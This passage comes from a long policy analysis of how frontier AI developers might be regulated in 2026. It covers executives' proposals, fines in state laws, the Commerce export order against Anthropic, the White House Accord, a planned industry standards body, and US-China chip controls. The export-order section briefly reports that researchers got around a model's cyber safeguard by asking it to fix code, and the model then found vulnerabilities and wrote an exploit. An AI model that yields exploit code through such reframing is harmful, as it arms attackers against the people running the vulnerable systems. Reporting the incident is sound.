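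Altman's July forum would withhold reliable access to advanced AI systems, which matters much less to a laboratory that builds its own. He doesn't say whether the forum, its member governments or the companies would cut off access. The penalty in his 2023 testimony, the loss of a licence, was much stronger.

State laws rely on fines. The 10^26 FLOP run described earlier would take about 37,000 H100 chips 90 days, or 80 million chip-hours, and would cost about $160 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.6% of that, and New York's $3 million for a repeat violation is about 2%. Neither fine would deter a company that expected to earn billions from the model.

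| Plan or law | What a developer could lose | Who holds the power | Is it in law? | Part played by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum | Access to advanced models | Not specified | No | None |
| Hassabis's standards body | Prestige, later the American market | Not specified | No | None |
| Amodei's national law | The right to release, train or use a model | A federal agency | No | Trigger at 10^25 FLOP in the June framework |
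| EU AI Act | The European market, and a share of turnover | European Commission | Yes | Trigger at 10^25 FLOP |
| California and New York laws | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | State officials | Yes, in New York from January 2027 | Trigger at 10^26 FLOP |

Only Amodei says plainly that the state should be able to stop a company against its will. Altman and Hassabis leave open who would do so. An Axios comparison, relayed in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), therefore overstates their agreement when it says all three want one body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to dangerous models.

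### The export order against Anthropic

The US government found a legal way to stop a company in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test the model and approved its release. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around a safeguard. According to Anthropic's account, reported by TechCentral, they asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials.

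On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without writing a public rule. Anthropic needed a licence to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

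The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report, describes a threat of civil and criminal penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, someone who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

Accounts differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. Bloomberg found none in the letter, while Reuters reported that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would get the models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* helps to reconcile the two accounts, because an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence is the legal test in one of the two provisions Lutnick cited. He seems to have stated the test without giving facts that met it.

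Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said that other public models could find the same flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after a security review.

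Anthropic complied with the order within hours. But the order rested on no published standard, so the company could not know in advance what would trigger it or what would end it. The department had not previously treated access to a model as an export, and Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Reddie asks what counts as an export when a model stays in the United States and foreigners use it through the cloud. A court might not get to answer, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review.

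A power with so few limits is easy to abuse. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Amazon's finding gave officials a separate reason to act in June, and there is no proof that they were retaliating, but the procedure would not have stopped them if they were. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any inconvenient company. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's standards body would not remove this power.

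Compute played no part in the episode. Anthropic kept its chips and could have trained its next model throughout the 18 days. That approach made sense if the danger was foreign hackers using Fable 5, but it would have done little against Amodei's main worry, a company using a dangerous model internally to build a successor.

### Taking away chips or cloud service

The US government can already cut a foreign developer off from American chips. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organisations that cannot receive specified American goods without a licence, and in January 2025 it added Zhipu, a Chinese AI company. Zhipu could still use the chips it had and buy Chinese ones. It kept developing models, and by July 2026 TechCentral described it as approaching frontier abilities. The listing may have slowed Zhipu down, but it did not subject the company to any safety rules.

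An American developer is harder to reach this way because export law does not cover selling a chip to an American company for a data centre in Texas, or renting that chip to another American company. The June order may have extended the law to more dealings with foreign customers. The department had long treated renting out computing power as a service outside the export rules, yet it now claims that access to a model is an export. The same reasoning could extend to remote access to chips, and Mondaq notes that the order has created uncertainty for cloud companies. But a regulator that wanted to cut off Anthropic or OpenAI would still need a new law.

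Congress could, without much technical difficulty, write a law forbidding chipmakers and cloud companies to supply any developer that a regulator had listed for breaking safety rules. The effect would be uneven. Anthropic rents much of its compute from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI relies on Microsoft and Oracle, among others, but Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres. To penalise Google DeepMind, the regulator would have to order Google to switch off its own machines, which is very close to ordering it to stop training.

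The regulator could also apply the penalty gradually, perhaps beginning by stopping deliveries of new chips. If training compute grows fourfold a year and all the growth comes from adding chips, a company that could not add any for six months would end up with half the training compute of a competitor that kept growing. That would be a serious loss to a frontier developer, but it would not disrupt service to existing customers. A complete cut-off would be much cruder, since a bank or hospital that used the developer's models would lose service.

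The United States may not need the power to cut off a company's compute. American companies generally obey court orders, and in June Anthropic took its models offline without anyone interfering with its data centres. Amodei's agency could get the same result by ordering a company to stop a training run. But an order against a model works only if the regulator knows about the model, while even a company training one in secret needs chips. A cloud company can also shut down machines in minutes if a developer loses control of its AI agents, while a court order may take days.

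None of the three executives proposes withholding chips from companies that don't comply. In October Altman described the loss of chips as something a dominant company might inflict on its rivals, Amodei would withhold chips from hostile countries, and Hassabis does not mention chips as a penalty. Their own companies would be the first targets, so the omission is unsurprising, and a legislator can infer little from it about whether the penalty would work.

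### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, Sundar Pichai signed for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, so Amodei was the only one of the three executives to sign. The other signatories were Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

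Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and make sure they do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and so will an outside auditor or evaluator. A board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

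Republic World and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quote nearly all of the one-page document, including all four layers. The quoted text does not mention compute, chips or data centres, and it sets no threshold for what counts as a frontier model. Nvidia, which sells most of the world's advanced AI chips, signed the accord but promised nothing in those passages about whom it would supply.

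The six AI companies that signed the accord with Trump did not agree on a penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and methods.

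A broken promise might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission has often treated broken public promises, for example about privacy, as deceptive practices. A signatory that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could face similar action. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder.

The signatories also disagree with the White House about what comes next. Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treats it as proof that the companies have accepted responsibility (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord says it might later make sense to turn its four layers into law. Congress would then have to add most of what makes a law enforceable, including a definition of the companies covered and consequences for those that fail to comply.

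### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting up their own regulator. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

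The Standards Authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is modeled on FINRA, as is Hassabis's framework. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that the authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not set out any enforcement powers. They originally wanted federal oversight, but the White House order that would have provided it did not win enough support within the administration.

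By mid-October the founders had still not agreed on key questions, according to Inc. Russia, which does not say what the questions were. Their public positions suggest at least two. One is who should hold final authority, since Amodei wants a government agency that can block a model and Hassabis wants a private body under federal supervision. The other is how far the companies can go before Congress acts. Altman said in September that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei's plan for agreed limits on progress, however, depends partly on such an exemption.

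The exemption matters more for a body without federal supervision. If the Authority asked Google, one of its founders, to stop renting chips to a company that refused its tests, the situation would resemble a case the Supreme Court decided in 1963. The New York Stock Exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone wires to a Dallas dealer's firms, which did not belong to the exchange, without explaining why or giving them a hearing. The court ruled that this broke antitrust law. Federal supervision gives FINRA much of its protection against such claims, as well as its power to make firms join. The Authority would start with neither, so its founders would run a considerable legal risk if they used their control of compute to discipline a competitor.

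Without those powers, the Authority's certificate could still be worth having. Large customers and insurers might insist on one, or the government might require it of companies that sell AI to federal agencies. A developer without such customers could ignore it.

The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models that developers agree to submit, but it cannot block a release. An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary process for companies to work with the government on new models. The Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* provides for classified benchmarks, which a private authority would probably need the government to run. CAISI could therefore do the most sensitive tests for the Authority, although the founders' plan gives the government no oversight role.

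What happened to Fable 5 may discourage companies from cooperating with any government tester. If the iTnews account is right, Anthropic submitted the model, got approval and lost the right to offer it to foreigners three days after release. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also issued the order. A company would have more reason to submit its models if passing the tests protected them from export orders, except when officials found new evidence of danger. None of the three plans includes such a promise.

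### Who would write the rules

Critics worry that the laboratories would write rules to suit themselves. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies' manifestos, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He thinks bank supervisors work only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Outside evaluators, he says, would either have salaries funded by the companies' backers or earn far less than the people they were checking and soon apply for jobs at the companies. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

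According to Inc. Russia, Zuckerberg and Huang oppose this kind of regulation because they think it would mainly protect the current leaders from competition. Neither man is neutral, since Meta competes with the Authority's founders and Nvidia gains from having many developers that buy chips. Their economic argument is still sound. If audits and reports cost $20 million a year, they would take 4% of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million and 0.1% of the revenue of one that earned $20 billion. A competitor with only one product to sell would also lose more from a 30-day delay.

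Advocates of regulation answer that small developers would be exempt. Anthropic's June framework has revenue and spending conditions, and Hassabis would cover only models that reach frontier scores. These limits would protect most start-ups, but compliance costs would begin when a start-up became a serious competitor. Legislators could soften this by phasing in the requirements over a year or two.

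A compute threshold also has an advantage over benchmark scores. The founders could choose tests that favour their own models, but a FLOP count is about the same whoever calculates it. The founders could still argue for a threshold that suits them.

The independent majority Hassabis proposes for the board partly answers Karpf. It would stop the companies from outvoting everyone else, but it would not provide staff who understand frontier models as well as the companies do. Hassabis also expects the laboratories to help write the first tests. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Authority's plan includes no such supervisor. TechCentral adds that African governments would have no voice on Hassabis's board, although the board would help decide which models their citizens could use.

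Amodei had already asked in June for a government power to block models, and in November he said that self-regulation was not enough, so Karpf overstates his case when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. Some of Amodei's proposals would also restrict Anthropic more than its own policies do. The waiting period he wants in law, for example, is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. Karpf is more convincing when he notes that Anthropic asks the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would cost its competitors more than it costs Anthropic.

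Among the critics, Karpf wants stronger government enforcement, including a Federal Trade Commission that holds companies liable for the harm their products do. Zuckerberg and Huang want fewer requirements, and both signed an accord that imposes no penalties. An agency that Congress created and funded would meet much of Karpf's objection but less of Zuckerberg and Huang's, because a new competitor would still have to pay for the audits.

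## China: chips as a barrier or an inducement

An American regulator could keep a model off the American market but could not order a laboratory in Beijing to stop a training run. To cover every developer of frontier models, an oversight body would need leverage over China. The strongest available is American control of advanced chips, which Washington could use to keep China behind in AI or to bring it into an agreement.

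### Whom each body would bind

The authority that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever described in 2023 would have covered developers above its threshold in any country. Altman's forum of July 2026 would cover only countries that committed to its rules. Hassabis's standards body would be American, and its only penalty, exclusion from the American market, would have little effect on most Chinese laboratories. They publish their best models for anyone to download, so a ban would mainly affect the American websites and companies hosting them.

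Amodei's coalition would start with democracies and deny chips to adversaries. In June he wrote that it would help democracies "contain and outcompete" governments that remained committed to repression.

Denying countries chips is the closest thing to a working sanction in any of these plans. The US government already does this, and companies that evade the restrictions risk prosecution. But it applies to countries outside the coalition, and Amodei specifies no penalty for members that ignore the coalition's safety rules.

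Unlike the sanctions that back the IAEA, American chip controls set no terms that a country could meet to end them. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, President Trump suggested in November that the United States could allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once the chips were no longer the most advanced. Both timelines would stay the same even if every Chinese laboratory adopted Amodei's tests.

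### What the executives told governments

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei attended a closed lunch with heads of government at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, in mid-June. The Indian Express, citing CNBC, reported that Amodei and Hassabis asked for international cooperation led by the United States. Amodei's version included shared access to frontier models and trade in chips and critical components that excluded China. Altman proposed the standards forum he set out in the *Financial Times* two weeks later.

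Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead. The Europeans were more worried about their own access, because the export order against Anthropic had come only days earlier. French President Macron said nobody would pay for American AI if they feared someone could shut it off at any moment.

On 23 September Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. China could accept all of these, and the list does not include the chip controls he had urged in Évian. He also told the council that no leader, company or nation could manage AI alone, according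 to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes Altman as saying that no country should use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on others.

The American government rejected global rules. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, as quoted in Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He said much the same in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In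 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Washington issues the export licences, so an international body could withhold chips as a penalty only with the consent of a government that opposes such a body.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" that forced other countries to take sides. He named no country, but the description fits Amodei's coalition fairly well. He urged governments to promote open-source models instead. President Xi had already offered in July to help developing countries build their AI capabilities, and he later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS countries. A government that disliked the coalition's terms could therefore still get good models from China, but advanced chips would be much harder to get there because China itself is short of them.

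### What export controls have achieved

In 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that whether Chinese companies kept making near-frontier models would depend on how many chips they could get. That December, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that chips and chipmaking tools were the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. At Davos a month later, Amodei compared letting Nvidia make AI chips for China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026).

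The evidence since then is mixed. The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the careers advice group 80,000 Hours. Yet across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier.

These two figures are hard to reconcile. If the effective compute behind the best models grows twelvefold a year, as assumed earlier, a country with a sixteenth of the compute and equally good algorithms would be about 13 months behind. A lag of six and a half months would correspond to a gap of only about fourfold. The comparison is crude, because much American compute serves customers instead of training models, but it suggests that Chinese developers are using their chips very efficiently or getting help from outside.

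Anthropic attributes this to outside help. In a May paper, it blamed smuggled chips, Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and the systematic distillation of American models. Some of the help was legal. The Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records described in Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). If all had been Nvidia H200s, which calculate at about the same speed as H100s, they could have completed a 10^26 FLOP run in under four days. The records do not show how many chips reached China, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 there.

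Critics think the export controls have helped Chinese chipmakers. A former congressman argues this in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), recalling a law he voted for in 1998 that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He sees the same thing happening now, since Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

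That growth looks smaller beside Nvidia's. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports a forecast, cited in Anthropic's paper, that Huawei would supply 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If Chinese laboratories had only Huawei's chips and the percentage kept halving every year, the American lead would, on the twelvefold assumption, grow by a little over three months a year, or by 10 to 17 months over the three to five years Amodei has in mind. That is about as much extra time as he wants, but most of it would come late, and two years of forecasts are weak evidence for a five-year trend.

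The next year should show whose explanation is better. Nvidia has stopped selling its best licensed chips to China, and the American government has begun to restrict Chinese use of data centres abroad. If China's lag grows well beyond six and a half months, leaks probably explain much of its success. If the lag stays the same, Chinese chips and algorithms are better than Anthropic thinks, or distillation makes up for the missing compute. Only a growing lag would support relying on chip controls for extra time.

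### The bills and the remote-access rule

By early December, Congress was close to passing much tighter export controls. Senators had added three bills to their version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law. Support grew in November after the Democrats won control of Congress and Nvidia's dealings with China came under scrutiny, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The White House had suggested changes but had not endorsed the bills. Eastland reported that the last negotiator whose approval was needed approved them on 3 December. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century.

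| Measure | What it would restrict | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, and Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad | Approved for the final defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Sales of chipmaking equipment to China by foreign companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron | Approved for the final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Exports of advanced chips without a way to track their location or monitor inventories | Approved for the final defence bill |
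| Commerce Department rule | Shipments of chips to overseas data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
| Remote Access Security Act | Remote access to controlled chips, where Commerce finds a serious risk | Passed by the House |

Remote access needs separate rules because the chips never enter China. A Chinese developer can rent time on a cluster in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result. The Commerce rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. A data-centre operator may also need a licence if it starts using its existing chips to supply significant compute to a company based in China, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

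Under the MATCH Act, American officials would first negotiate with allied governments, then apply the controls to those countries' companies whether or not the governments had agreed. The Dutch government has a lot to lose, because ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators softened one provision so that foreign companies could service restricted machines already in China with the US government's permission.

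The House version of AI OVERWATCH, as first introduced, would give Congress 30 days to block certain export licences by passing a joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds majority to stop a sale the president wanted. The outright ban on Blackwell-class chips is therefore the stronger provision.

Chipmakers had called location tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That objection became considerably weaker on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that it would require customers outside the United States that rent out AI chips to install software that can report the chips' location for government audits. Congress wants such a system for catching smugglers, but it could also help to verify a deal with China, because inspectors checking compliance with an international agreement would need the same information.

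### The talks with Beijing

Beijing denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains when they were first added to the defence legislation in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing responded to the November rule by threatening countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead.

The US and China still announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents, after Xi's visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting was due by November.

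The summit in Shenzhen seems to have served that purpose. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, reporting Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI remained under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

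None of this limits how fast either country develops AI or gives either side a right to inspect anything. The governments have not announced compulsory tests or a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, the first steps in Amodei's plan, although sharing test methods would help prepare for them.

Chips came up neither in Trump's opening remarks nor in the Chinese account of the meeting. But Trump had put off tougher chip limits before the trip, according to American press reports, and said that it was unwise to insult China just before arriving. Access to chips was thus helping to win goodwill for talks about tariffs and farm goods, though nobody seems to have offered it in exchange for a commitment on AI safety. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

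### The security dilemma

In what political scientists call a security dilemma, one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened, and the other's response leaves both less safe. Denying China chips could easily produce one. Washington withholds chips because it fears Chinese military AI. Beijing cannot tell whether the resulting American lead is meant for defence or domination, so it spends more on its own chips and is less willing to admit inspectors who might reveal how far behind it is. Washington then takes the spending and secrecy as proof that it was right to withhold the chips.

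*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against Amodei that if AI is as dangerous as its makers claim, great-power competition is "suicidally reckless" and only international cooperation can make the technology safe. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, is more sympathetic to Amodei. He accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to deter attack. But he asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and how a modest lead in models would turn into military dominance.

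Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen makes the problem worse, because a Chinese official who believed it would have good reason to do whatever it took to avoid falling three years behind in AI.

He replies that a lead provides time and leverage. With a lead of a few months, American companies cannot slow down for long without being overtaken, whereas a lead of two years would let them spend one year on safety and still be ahead. The lead would also give China a reason to negotiate, since the alternative would be to fall further behind.

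The argument about time is partly right. A government will accept a slowdown more readily if it does not fear losing, and the calculations above suggest that tighter controls might eventually add a year to the American lead. But the lead itself protects only against China. It reduces the risk of an accident in an American laboratory only if the companies use it to slow down, and Trump has said that he will not make them.

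The argument about leverage is weaker because Amodei has not said what China could do to get the controls lifted. The history of arms control, which he draws on, suggests this matters. The first SALT agreement does not help his case, because the Soviet Union signed it in 1972, after catching up with the United States in numbers of long-range missiles. The treaty on medium-range missiles helps it more. In 1979 NATO announced that it would station new American missiles in Europe unless Moscow agreed to limits. The missiles began to arrive in 1983, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their land-based missiles of that class. NATO's pressure worked partly because Moscow knew from the start what would end it.

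### Chips in return for inspection

An offer to China could follow the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states accept safeguards partly in return for access to civilian technology. None of the three executives has proposed this for chips. Altman came closest with the fund for computing capacity he suggested in 2024. Amodei would admit less aligned countries to his coalition if they met its standards, but those include rejecting AI-powered repression, which Beijing would probably see as a demand to change its political system. An inspection agreement would require less, since China would only have to let outsiders check how its large data centres were being used.

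Such an agreement might release chips in stages. The United States would license a batch for named data centres, with location checks on every chip. Inspectors would monitor large training runs at those sites, and the United States would license the next batch only if they found no violation. After a violation, China would keep the chips it had already received, but these would quickly lose value as developers elsewhere moved to newer ones. The penalty would therefore grow each month without anyone seizing chips.

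Renting chips to Chinese developers would give the United States more control than selling them. If the developers used chips in a data centre in Singapore, the operator could keep records of every job and cut off a customer within minutes. The November rule requires licences for much of this business but does not ban it outright. The Commerce Department could grant licences on condition that the customer accepted monitoring, though it wrote the rule to keep Chinese companies out.

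Amodei could object that the chips would strengthen China's armed forces. Nuclear suppliers can sell reactors and fuel while holding back the technology for enriching uranium, but a chip that trains a medical model can also train one that plans attacks. Inspectors would have to distinguish the two uses, and nobody has shown that they can do so reliably without seeing the developer's secrets.

Inspectors would also need access to Chinese-made chips. If Huawei's chips are half as fast as the H100, a secret 10^26 FLOP training run over 90 days would need about 74,000 of them, roughly an eighth of what the company shipped in the first half of 2026. If inspectors had no right to inspect the sites that use these chips, China could train a forbidden model there while following the rules on its imported chips. Beijing would surely demand inspections of American data centres in return, which OpenAI,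 Google and Anthropic would resist for commercial reasons and the White House on principle.

The best time to make the offer depends on how fast Huawei grows. If the forecast in Anthropic's paper is right, American chips will be even more attractive to China in a few years, and Washington would lose little bargaining power by waiting. If the former congressman is right, China will need them less each year, and Washington should make the offer soon. Either way, work on the inspection system would have to start well before the offer, because it could take years to build.
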